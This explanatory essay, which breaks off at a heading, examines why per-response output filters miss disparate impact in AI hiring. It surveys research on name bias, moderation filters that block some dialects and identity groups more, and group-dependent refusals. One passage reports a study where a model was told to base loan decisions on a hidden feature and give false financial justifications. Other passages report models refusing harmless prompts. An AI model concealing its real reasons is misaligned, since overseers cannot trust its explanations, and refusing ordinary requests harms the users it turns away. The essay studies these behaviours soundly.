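# Content filters, disparate impact and the oversight of AI decisions in aggregate

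## Discrimination in one decision and discrimination across many

Disparate treatment and disparate impact are the two main kinds of discrimination in United States employment law. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact occurs when a facially neutral practice, one that applies to everyone in the same form and doesn't mention a protected trait, disadvantages one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The distinction matters for AI because output filters, a common safeguard, check one response at a time, while disparate impact can be seen only by counting many decisions together.

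### Two kinds of discrimination

A protected group is a set of people who share a protected trait. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work. Its *Who is protected from employment discrimination?* lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, genetic information and age (40 or older). The law covers men as well as women, and White applicants as well as Black ones.

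In 1967 Feliberto Trujillo, a dockman at a trucking company's Denver terminal, applied to drive long-distance routes. A personnel officer told him that he had one strike against him because he was a Chicano, and "there isn't a Chicano driver in the system." The U.S. Supreme Court retold the conversation in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) and called disparate treatment the easiest kind of discrimination to understand.

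Disparate impact can arise without any such remark. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) gives an example from the same line of work. In 2021, the EEOC, which Charlotte Burrows chaired from 2021 to 2025, won relief for women whom another trucking company had turned down as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. The women would have had no claim if the company had shown that the test measured something the job requires and if no less discriminatory alternative had existed. That rule goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress later wrote it into law.

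A single remark exposed what happened to Trujillo. Each woman who failed the test saw only her own result, but the pattern was in the pass rates. Staff lawyers at the EEOC (2000) wrote in an informal letter that an employer can be liable without intending to discriminate, and that the person who complains usually has to prove the effect with statistics.

### A thousand applicants

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen 1,000 job applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The model advances 240 people from group A and 100 from group B to an interview. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, which is 40% for group A and 25% for group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.625. Under a federal rule of thumb from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is treated as evidence of adverse impact.

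The other 660 people get a rejection letter, 360 of them in group A and 300 in group B. Every letter is polite and mentions no group. If group B had advanced at group A's rate, 160 of its members would have reached an interview instead of 100. Nobody could tell from the 300 letters which 60 people would have made up the difference.

A system like this usually involves two organisations. The developer builds the model, and the deployer, here the employer, uses it to make or support decisions about people. Either may add an output filter, a program that checks a model's response, usually together with its prompt, against a list of prohibited content such as slurs or threats, then passes or blocks the response. The filter passes all 660 letters because none contains anything on the list.

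The counts show that group B did worse, but not why. People discussing bias in AI often conflate three possible causes of a complaint about such a system: openly biased language, hidden unequal treatment, and a neutral criterion with an unequal effect.

### Openly biased language and hidden unequal treatment

Openly biased language is the easiest sign of discrimination to spot. If a rejection letter told an applicant that people from group B rarely fit in at the company, a filter with a rule against demeaning statements about groups would probably block it. That is useful, but blocking the letter does not reverse the rejection.

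Hidden unequal treatment leaves no such trace. The same file gets different answers under different names, and each answer reads well on its own. Researchers look for it with a counterfactual test, which changes only a person's apparent group and compares the decisions. The classic version tested human employers. As *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in 2004 that identical résumés drew 50% more callbacks under White-sounding names than under African American ones. The employer with 1,000 applicants could similarly run group B's 400 files through the model again under group A names. If 160 files now advance instead of 100, the names account for the whole shortfall.

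*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied this kind of test to 14 language models and 6,007 job postings. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White-coded names by 2.12 percentage points. In pairs of otherwise identical files, it approved only the White-coded name 953 times and only the Black-coded name 443 times. Models released from July 2024 onward showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black-coded names, which reached 3.01 points in a small model from Meta. With gaps of that size, about 8 to 12 people in a group of 400 would lose an interview, so sixty is far more than names alone seem to account for in these models. The newer models that favour Black-coded names are also treating people unequally.

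Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal a bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for detecting biases that models leave out of their written reasoning. To test the method, the researchers planted biases in a model that decided loan applications. In one condition, they told the model to let a chosen feature of the application sway its decisions, to leave that feature out of its reasoning, and to justify each decision by standard financial factors alone. In the other, they told the model to cite the feature openly, and the method correctly recognised all 40 of those biases as openly stated. The experiment doesn't show how often models hide their reasons unprompted, but it suggests that the written reasons for a biased decision would look like ordinary remarks about income and debt.

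There is some evidence that, even without such instructions, how models act can differ from what they say about groups. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found significant bias in the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o to direct questions in 1 of 12 cases. When the same model played characters with an assigned attribute, such as a gender or a political ideology, the characters acted significantly differently by group in 11 of the 12. This is only indirect evidence about hiring, because the model was playing members of a group rather than choosing between them, but it is a reason to doubt that a model that gives unbiased answers will also make unbiased decisions.

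Treating a person worse because of a protected trait is disparate treatment even when the employer hides the reason. Few employers state the reason as openly as the personnel officer in Denver did, and in *Teamsters* the government also presented statistics. In March 1971 the company had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom 8 were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames, while these groups made up 5% and 4% of its whole workforce. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the figures together with testimony about more than 40 specific incidents, and noted that courts can sometimes infer a discriminatory motive from different treatment alone.

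Output filters miss disparate impact, and they catch disparate treatment only when the output expresses it openly. A model that prefers one set of names without stating the preference gets past them as easily as a model that has no such preference. A harder legal question is whether an employer who did not know about the preference had the motive that a disparate treatment claim requires. The answer affects who is liable, but the filter misses the preference either way.

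### A neutral criterion with an unequal effect

Now suppose that names make no difference. The model rejects every applicant with an employment gap of more than a year and advances half of the rest, regardless of group. Such gaps are more common in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| With a gap of more than a year | 120 | 200 |
| Without such a gap | 480 | 200 |
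| Advanced (half of those without a gap) | 240 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 25% |

The totals are the same as before, but this model would pass a name-swap test perfectly. Even if every letter gave the true reason for the rejection, the filter would have nothing to block. The gap acts here as a proxy, a neutral variable correlated with a protected trait.

Employers do look at career gaps. MyPerfectResume, a company that sells help with résumés, surveyed 1,000 US human-resources employees in March 2026 for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026). According to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, 51% of employers in the survey use AI to flag "risky" applicants, such as job hoppers or people with career gaps. MyPerfectResume has an interest in worrying job seekers, so the figure is better evidence that the practice exists than of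 how common it is.

Rejecting applicants for gaps in employment most obviously harms people who took time out for children or illness. *BiasLab* (2026) cites research that linked interrupted work histories to wage penalties of up to 31% for returning mothers. On illness, the EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) gives the example, as summarised by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), of a chatbot that rejects everyone who reports a significant gap. The rejection may be unlawful if an applicant's gap came from treatment for a disability and the applicant could do the job. That example rests on a separate rule of disability law, which protects the individual whom the tool screens out and does not require comparing selection rates.

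The disparity opens an inquiry but does not make a gap criterion unlawful in itself. *PopResume* (2026) treats the remaining question as a causal one, which is whether the difference arises through qualifications that the job really requires or through a proxy for the group. There is little evidence on this for employment gaps. All ten language models tested in *BiasLab* leaned towards the view that candidates with gaps perform as well as others, but the paper calls this a position, not an established empirical finding. A model's answer to a general question about gaps is also weak evidence of how it would rank actual files.

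A screening system does not have to consider employment gaps. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) examined one that matches applicants on skills and experience and ignores the continuity of their employment. It found no way for an irregular career to lead to discrimination within the matching step, though a recruiter or client could still hold a gap against someone later. Using gaps as a screening criterion is therefore a design choice.

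The boundary between hidden unequal treatment and disparate impact is less sharp in practice than in the example. In 2018 it emerged that a résumé-ranking model at Amazon had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The word is not a name or an explicit statement of the applicant's sex, but it suggests that the applicant is a woman. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) found that current models largely suppress stereotypes when a label or a name signals someone's identity, but do so less reliably when other characteristics only imply it. A model could therefore pass a test that swaps only names and still mark down a résumé that mentions a women's chess club.

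### Screening at scale

The kind of oversight worth having depends on whether a better filter, with a longer list or a more capable model, could ever detect disparate impact, or whether any program that reads responses one at a time will inherently miss it. If reading single letters cannot reveal the 60 missing interviews, someone has to keep a record of the decisions, count them by group and answer for the difference. The remaining question is how much of that job belongs to the developer, the deployer or a regulator.

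The question is now a practical one because models take part in much ordinary hiring. SHRM, a US association for human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in human resources, rising to 60% among those with at least 5,000 employees. A recap from SHRM (2026) lists résumé screening among the common uses. The panel probably overstates AI use at the typical small firm. Using nationally representative data from the US Census Bureau, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. In both sources, use is higher among large organisations, which also have the most applicants to sort.

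Most employers say that people remain involved. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 survey of hiring managers in which only 6% said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. How much human review helps depends on what the reviewer looks at. A recruiter who opens only the 340 files that the model advanced will never see the other 660, and one who reads every letter still sees them one at a time, much as the filter does.

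A single bad criterion can also affect more people when a model applies it. A manager who dislikes career gaps affects only the applicants that manager reviews, while a model that penalises them does so in every application it processes, possibly for several employers at once. Burrows, protesting against the Trump administration's attack on disparate impact law, warns that tools nobody can show to predict job performance screen out capable people "quietly and at scale". Employers may not be making up for the reduced federal oversight. In SHRM's survey, 56% of the human-resources professionals said that their organisations did not formally measure the success of their AI investments. An employer that has not checked whether its screening tool works is unlikely to have counted the tool's decisions by group.

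## What an output filter sees when a model makes hiring decisions

The employer with 1,000 applicants could add an output filter to its screening system with a few lines of code. OpenAI offers a free one called the moderation endpoint. OpenAI's documentation shows how to request moderation scores in the same call that asks GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship model, for a response. OpenAI also publishes the filter's categories and the format of its results, so a reader can follow an applicant's letter through it step by step.

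### One letter at a time

The employer's software sends the model an applicant's file and requests a decision and a letter. The model writes that the company is grateful for the application but will not take it further. A separate moderation model then scores the file and the letter, and the software receives one set of results for each.

The filter gives the letter 13 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harmful content. A higher score means greater confidence that the text belongs in the category. Six categories are broad: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other seven are narrower versions of these, such as threatening harassment or instructions for self-harm. Each category also gets a yes-or-no mark, and an overall mark called "flagged" shows whether the filter classifies the text as potentially harmful. An employer that finds these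 marks too strict or lax can set its own threshold on the scores, for example by acting on any letter that scores above 0.5 for hate.

No category covers discrimination as such. The nearest is hate, which OpenAI defines as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate based on" caste, disability status, ethnicity, gender, nationality, race, religion or sexual orientation. A letter that called people from group B lazy would probably qualify. "We would rather have a man in this role" is harder to place because it describes disparate treatment without expressing obvious hatred. Age is not on the list, although US employment law protects older workers. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a fact sheet on the filter, assigns hateful content about unlisted groups, such as chess players, to harassment. Abuse of older applicants would presumably count as harassment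 too.

The moderation endpoint returns scores alongside the model's response but doesn't block anything. The employer's software then withholds the letter, passes it to a person or sends it anyway. OpenAI advises developers not to block a response automatically on the basis of a score. Even a response that refuses a harmful request can set off the filter because it discusses the subject.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, shows what can happen in practice when a filter blocks an answer. *Output guardrails* (2024), which records a design decision for the service, explains that testers who tried to provoke bad answers found problems that better prompts seemed unlikely to fix. The developers considered a separate check for each rule, which would have been easier to inspect but slower and more expensive. For their pilot they chose a single check,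 in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews each answer after the chatbot writes it. If an answer fails, the user gets a standard message that doesn't name the broken rule. In a hiring system with the same design, the applicant would get an error message instead of a letter. The employer could instead have the model rewrite the letter, but the new version would deliver the same rejection in safer words.

Llama Guard, a family of filters from Meta that anyone can download, works in much the same way. The filter is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Its score is the probability that the first token it produces, a word or part of a word, is the one for "unsafe", and a threshold turns that score into a yes or no. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for one version, lists 14 categories, including hate. The newer Llama Guard 4 also handles images, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*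 describes it as a filter for both inputs and outputs. *Llama Guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's software documentation, specifies that the filter in that software accepts one prompt and, optionally, one response, so it does not accept a batch.

Either filter should flag none of the 1,000 letters, apart from the odd mistake. Lowering the threshold would not help. If every rejection uses the same template, all 660 letters get practically the same score for their own text, so any threshold blocks all of them or none. If the model words each letter afresh, a low threshold selects letters by their wording. Llama Guard classifies the response in the context of the prompt, so the contents of an applicant's file can also change the score. This creates a separate problem, because the filter's mistakes could fall more heavily on some groups.

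A screening system doesn't have to produce letters. The model might return a single word, or it might act as an agent and call a tool in the employer's recruitment software to change applicant 417's status to "rejected". OpenAI's filter covers the contents of such calls when they appear in the conversation, but this call contains only the applicant's number and the word "rejected".

### Why every allocation gets the same verdict

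No filter of this kind could do better. An allocation is a complete list of who advances and who doesn't. Each applicant can get one of two decisions, so there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible allocations for 1,000 applicants, a number with 302 digits. Suppose the filter permits both decisions for every applicant, because neither a polite invitation nor a polite rejection contains anything prohibited. The filter then passes every letter, so its record for the batch is 1,000 passes under every possible allocation.

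Let *d<sub>i</sub>* be the decision about applicant *i*, and let *F*(*i*, *d<sub>i</sub>*) be the filter's verdict on the letter. If *F*(*i*, advance) = *F*(*i*, reject) = pass for every *i*, then the list of verdicts *F*(1, *d*<sub>1</sub>), …, *F*(1000, *d*<sub>1000</sub>) is the same whatever the decisions are. The selection rates depend on the decisions, so the verdicts carry no information about the rates.

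Here are four of the allocations that advance 340 people:

| Advanced from group A (of 600) | Advanced from group B (of 400) | Selection rates, A and B | Adverse impact ratio | Letters blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | 136 | 34% and 34% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 240 | 100 | 40% and 25% | 0.625 | 0 |
| 340 | 0 | 57% and 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 340 | 0% and 85% | 0 | 0 |

An employer that advances nobody from group B gets the same filter record as one with equal selection rates.

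Making the filter more accurate would not help. OpenAI's fact sheet reports an AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, of 0.790 for hate and 0.950 for sexual content. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong in the category, recall is the share of texts in the category that the filter flags, and a perfect filter scores 1. The filter could do better on hate, but that would mean making fewer mistakes about which texts express hatred. None of the 1,000 letters expresses hatred, so a perfect filter would pass them all.

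A filter could also examine more than the text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, describes classifiers, focused on sensitive domains, that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. A similar classifier might one day detect that a model is using an applicant's sex in a decision, which would expose some hidden unequal treatment one response at a time. It would not detect this in a model that applies the neutral employment-gap rule, which doesn't use sex.

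The argument so far depends mainly on the assumption that both decisions are permitted for every applicant. An employer could weaken this assumption by giving the filter rules about who must advance or be rejected. Suppose the rules require the model to advance 50 outstanding applicants from each group and to reject 200 from each who lack a required licence. A filter that reads the files could enforce these rules, which would settle half of the 1,000 cases. The other 500 applicants, 350 from group A and 150 from group B, could still go either way. The model could advance 190 of the 350 and 50 of the 150, which, with the 50 outstanding applicants from each group, gives the original totals of 240 and 100. It could also advance 154 and 86, which gives both groups a selection rate of 34%. The filter would pass both allocations. Rules about individual cases can prevent some bad decisions and narrow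 the range of possible selection rates, but the filter still can't detect differences within that range.

Prohibiting more content only partly helps. Suppose the employer finds that employment gaps cause the disparity and adds a rule against rejecting people for them. The filter can now block any letter that gives a gap as the reason. If the letters give no reason, the filter has less evidence, because the model in the example also rejects half of the applicants without a gap, and their letters look the same. The filter could flag all 320 rejections of people with a gap, but it could not distinguish those whom a fair process would also have rejected. The rule is still worth having, but someone has to compare selection rates, or at least suspect a difference, before knowing to write it.

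The argument also assumes that the filter has no memory, group labels or outcome data. Memory is the easiest to add, since a program can keep a running count of decisions. But the count alone would show only that 340 of 1,000 people advanced, which is true of all four allocations in the table. If an employer instead pasted every file into one prompt and asked for a shortlist, the whole allocation would appear in a single response, but a list of 340 applicant numbers wouldn't show which groups the applicants belong to.

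*Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, by Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, examines a different kind of safeguard, instructions in a model's prompt that are meant to steer its decisions, including judgements of résumé quality and predictions of whether offenders will reoffend. The paper evaluates these instructions by comparing the overall distribution of the model's outputs with that of a reference dataset. This aggregate measure can show that an instruction makes a model too harsh or too lenient. Used alone on the 1,000 applicants, however, it would not distinguish the unequal allocation from the equal one, because 34% of applicants advance in both. Das Antar and colleagues recommend a demographically balanced reference dataset, but finding this disparity would still require repeating the comparison for each group, which can't be done without the labels.

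If the program had both a memory and group labels, it could calculate the 40% and 25% rates. But it would no longer have an obvious letter to block, because no single one of the 300 rejections in group B is the violation. The useful response is to alert someone who can change the criterion, and a program that does this is effectively a monitoring system.

Outcome data, such as how well the people hired later perform, matter for deciding whether the disparity is justified, though the employer doesn't need them to calculate an adverse impact ratio. A filter can't have these data when it reads a rejection letter on the day the model writes it. Even a year later, the employer would have performance records only for the people it hired, which makes it hard to say how the rejected applicants would have done.

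### Training and pre-release tests

A fair reply to the argument is that developers do more than filter outputs. They train models against bias, test them before release and monitor them afterwards, and they can set conditions on their use.

Unlike a filter that only reads the letters, training can change a model's decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company trains its Claude models to have character traits that help them treat opposing political views evenly. It calls political even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias in Claude". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on many worked examples of how to apply the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Training of this general kind may partly explain why newer models no longer favour White-coded names as GPT-3.5-turbo did.

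Training can change how a model makes decisions, but it doesn't measure the decisions the model makes in real use. It also has limited influence over criteria set by the employer. If the prompt tells the model to reject applicants with long employment gaps, a model that follows instructions well will do so consistently, even if it has little or no prejudice of its own.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is among the best-known pre-release tests. It uses multiple-choice questions designed to draw out stereotypes. In the ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer. One might describe an older and a younger applicant waiting for an interview, then ask which of them struggles with computers. The correct answer is that there is not enough information, and a model that picks the older applicant has relied on a stereotype.

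Current models do very well on these questions. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports 100% accuracy on the ambiguous questions and a bias score of 0.01%. The two figures are linked, since a model that always answers correctly gives no stereotyped answers. Scores this close to perfect also make it hard to tell from this test whether a later model is better.

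The larger problem for hiring is that when an employer asks for "advance" or "reject," a screening model can't answer "not enough information," which is the correct answer on BBQ when a question leaves out the necessary facts. A model could answer every BBQ question correctly and still reject everyone with a long employment gap, because that rule requires no belief about either group. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks information, but it uses prepared questions instead of an employer's real applicants, and it doesn't produce a selection rate.

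Developers describe their other tests in system cards, the reports they publish on the safety of new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic included BBQ, political even-handedness and election integrity among its tests of bias and integrity. None of the three has the model choose between job applicants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes that model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor and slightly weaker on election integrity, though within the margin of error. We can learn little about hiring from these results, though they matter for a chatbot that millions of people ask about politics. Political opinion also isn't on the EEOC's list of protected traits.

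The method used in the political tests would carry over to hiring. Claude Mythos Preview declined 13.5% of political prompts, up from 4.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Section 8*, its refusals were spread evenly across ideological perspectives. No single refusal could have shown that pattern, so somebody had to label the prompts by political side and count the refusals for each, just as one would label applicants by group and count rejections. A developer could run that comparison on a few thousand test résumés before release. It would be much closer to the hiring problem than BBQ, although it would still miss any criteria a particular employer adds later.

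OpenAI's cards focus on whether responses break its policies. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests into one, which uses difficult conversations drawn from real use to check whether the model produces disallowed content. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with the seven findings OpenAI considers most important about the model's safety. They range from its hacking ability to its behaviour with users under 18, and none concerns unequal decisions about people the model evaluates. The card's main safety benchmarks report a "safe completion rate", which measures how often the model's responses and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. By that measure, an ordinary rejection letter would count as safe regardless of who received it.

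### Human review and monitoring in use

Developers can also set conditions in their usage policies, such as requiring a person to review high-stakes decisions. This could help individual applicants, because a reviewer might notice that the model has misread a date or overlooked a qualification. In the example with name bias, an attentive reviewer might rescue some of the 60.

Requiring a review of each decision has the same weakness as the filter in guarding against disparate impact. A reviewer who sees one file at a time and would accept either decision for a borderline applicant will approve an unequal allocation of those decisions as readily as an equal one. An employer could document 1,000 careful reviews and fully comply with the policy while its adverse impact ratio stayed at 0.625. To prevent this, the policy would also have to require that the reviewer receive the totals by group.

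Monitoring by developers comes closest to the missing oversight of decisions in aggregate, because it already combines data from many conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a fresh final response to each, and labelled the results automatically. It used these labels to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. The same method predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of turns with the previous model to 0.07% with the new one. Developers can therefore measure rates across a whole population of responses and detect changes too small to spot by reading responses one at a time.

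However, OpenAI measured rates of prohibited content, so a thousand polite hiring letters would add 1,000 turns to the total and no violations. The letters would probably not be in the data anyway, because OpenAI drew its sample for these forecasts from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their conversations to improve its models. An employer's screening software would normally connect to the model directly.

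Some of OpenAI's other safeguards also look across conversations. The GPT-5.6 card mentions automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations, including patterns that no single moment would make clear. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations, in evaluations about self-harm and violence, where a user's intentions may become apparent only gradually. Such a system tracks signs of danger over time, and an employer's 1,000 routine files contain none, however unequal the results.

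To find the disparity, a monitoring system would have to link the 1,000 separate requests from one hiring round, extract the decision from each and match it to the applicant's group. A developer might manage the first two steps from its own records. The third is harder, because a résumé rarely states a person's race and guessing it from a name introduces errors. An employer that asks applicants for their race on a separate form could calculate the disparity in a spreadsheet.

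## When the filter itself falls harder on some groups

A spreadsheet that counts the model's decisions by group could also count the filter's. A filter makes a mistake when it blocks acceptable text (a false positive) or allows text that the rules prohibit (a false negative).

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants also runs a filter that sets aside cover letters it marks as hateful or sexual. No letter is actually hateful or sexual, but the filter sets aside 12 of the 600 from group A and 32 of the 400 from group B, so its false-positive rate is 2% for group A and 8% for group B. A recruiter who came across one of the 32 letters, perhaps from an applicant who had volunteered for a gay helpline, would see a silly mistake and might report it as a bug. The recruiter would need the counts for both groups to see that the mistakes are four times as common in group B.

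Comparing pass rates almost hides a fourfold difference in the filter's error rates. The filter passes 98% of group A's letters and 92% of group B's, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8. But it wrongly blocks 2% of group A's letters and 8% of group B's.

### How a neutral rule blocks some groups more

A rule against hateful text names no group, but a filter learns to apply it from examples and can come to treat any words that often accompany abuse as signs of it. Insults aimed at gay people tend to contain the word "gay", so the filter may also flag a wedding announcement that uses the word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that researchers described this problem with identity words in 2018. A year later, others found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African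 American English.

Reclaimed slurs cause similar trouble, because group members use among themselves a word that outsiders use as an insult. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, which often repeats the hateful language it answers.

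A filter can be biased against a dialect through the toxicity scores it relies on. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used open model scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. A filter that applies one threshold to everyone's scores then blocks African American English more often.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) varied the dialect of prompts while trying to keep their content the same. They took 4,616 prompts for image generators, about half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. A second model translated the rewritten prompts back as a check that their meaning had not changed. The table compares an open-source filter called NSFW-T with OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

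| Variety of English | Acceptable prompts blocked by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T blocks far more acceptable prompts in some dialects. OpenAI's filter blocks almost no acceptable prompts in any variety, but it misses slightly more harmful ones in most dialects. To test whether unfamiliar spelling alone could explain the results, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos barely changed how many acceptable prompts NSFW-T blocked.

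NSFW-T's results are the clearest example of disparate impact in this research, with dialect acting as a proxy for ethnicity. Because the content stays the same across dialects, it is hard to see what need the extra blocks serve. A machine wrote the dialect prompts, so the exact rates may not hold for real speakers. Jamaican English also fared better than standard English with this filter.

### Audits of moderation filters

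Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation services on about 568,000 texts, from online comments to film summaries. They tagged texts related to any of nine identity groups, kept only those that a filter should pass, and divided each group's false-positive rate by the overall rate. A result of 1 means that the group's rate equals the overall rate. For services that return only scores, they compared median scores instead.

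On the comments, OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged text about non-Christian religions at 2.19 times its overall rate. On a newer collection, mostly film and television summaries, its worst result was for text about men, which it wrongly flagged at 5.05 times its overall rate. Anthropic's Claude, when prompted to moderate that collection, wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable texts about men, compared with 8% of acceptable texts overall.

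These figures show an unequal effect but not its cause. Summaries of films about men may contain more fighting, and violence was the most common theme in a sample of wrongly flagged texts from the newer collection. Proebsting and colleagues tested the cause more directly with short template sentences that differ only in the identity word. OpenAI's filter had no false positives on these sentences for six of the nine groups, but it flagged acceptable sentences with LGBT terms at 3.59 times its overall rate.

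If changing only the identity word in a text changes the filter's decision, that looks like disparate treatment. But the legal category fits imperfectly, because the filter reacts to what a text is about, not who wrote it. It may block a straight woman's text about her gay brother while leaving a gay man's text about his garden unaffected.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared four closed classifiers, mostly on comments that each mentioned one identity group. They measured the gap between the share of comments marked unsafe for a majority group and for all other groups combined. For OpenAI's filter, the gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Some groups may attract more hostile comments, so they repeated the comparison using only negative comments about a group. The gaps were still largest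 for sexual orientation.

A filter that blocks nearly everything can treat groups equally and still be a bad filter. Google's classifier had almost no gap, much like a baseline that marked comments at random, but it marked far more comments unsafe than the other three did. Hartmann and colleagues saw the same tendency when Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of which were hateful.

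Achara and Chhabra found OpenAI's filter the least fair of the four they tested, while Hartmann and colleagues found it the least biased of five when they swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences. Both findings can be right because only the swap test holds the rest of the text constant. Achara and Chhabra compared different comments about different groups and did not check whether each flag was correct, so we can't tell from the gaps they found whether the filter treats groups unequally or the comments themselves differ.

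In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended the count to pretraining filters, which remove unwanted text before a model learns from it. They tested four of these filters and three guardrails, which filter text while a model is in use, on sentences from an archive of web pages. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of sentences that mentioned women and 19.4% of those that mentioned men. The widest gap was between sentences that mentioned Central Americans (95.9%) and those that mentioned Western Europeans (6.5%).

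These gaps are large but hard to interpret. The comparison covers only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, and those sentences differ in more than the group they mention. A blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, so sexual content may explain much of that gap. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged, which points to many false positives. But the researchers oversampled cases on which the systems disagreed, so the figure is not a general error rate. The audit shows that filtering removes mentions of some groups more often, but not whether the group, the topic or the wording is responsible.

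### Refusals that depend on the group

A model can also refuse a request without a separate filter. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested whether refusals depend on which group a harmful request targets. Khorramrouz and Levy prepared 800 requests with a blank for the group, such as one for an essay on why its members should not hold important jobs in technology. They filled each blank with each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

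A safe model would refuse all of these requests. The three models refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender, and least often when the target was American, Canadian, French, Taoist, or men or women, except that GPT-4o's refusal rates did not differ significantly by gender. Since only the target group changed, this is the best evidence of unequal treatment in the research on refusals. The models give less protection to the groups with lower refusal rates, so they treat French people worse than Mexicans here.

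The same protectiveness can suppress ordinary speech. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on harmless and harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An older version refused to answer a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Models that refused more harmless prompts weren't reliably safer, as those refusals had almost no correlation with compliance with harmful requests across the 21 models. The prompts differed between groups, however, so the refusal rates alone don't prove that the group's name caused the refusals.

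Refusals may also depend on who is asking. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a biography of an invented user before making a sensitive request. The model refused forbidden information more often to women than to men, and more often to Asian-American users than to other ethnic groups. But the model had also written the biographies, and they differed in other ways. For example, the Asian-American ones always named the country the family came from, while the White ones often did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ethnicity from that of such details. Unequal refusal is also not universal. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 and a LLaMA model refused nobody in their test, whatever the user's identity.

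Many fairness audits would miss these disparities. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate generative models, points out that auditors often discard refusals as missing data and assess only the remaining answers. If a model refuses one group's requests twice as often but answers the rest equally well, such an audit finds no disparity.

### Do identity words predict abuse?

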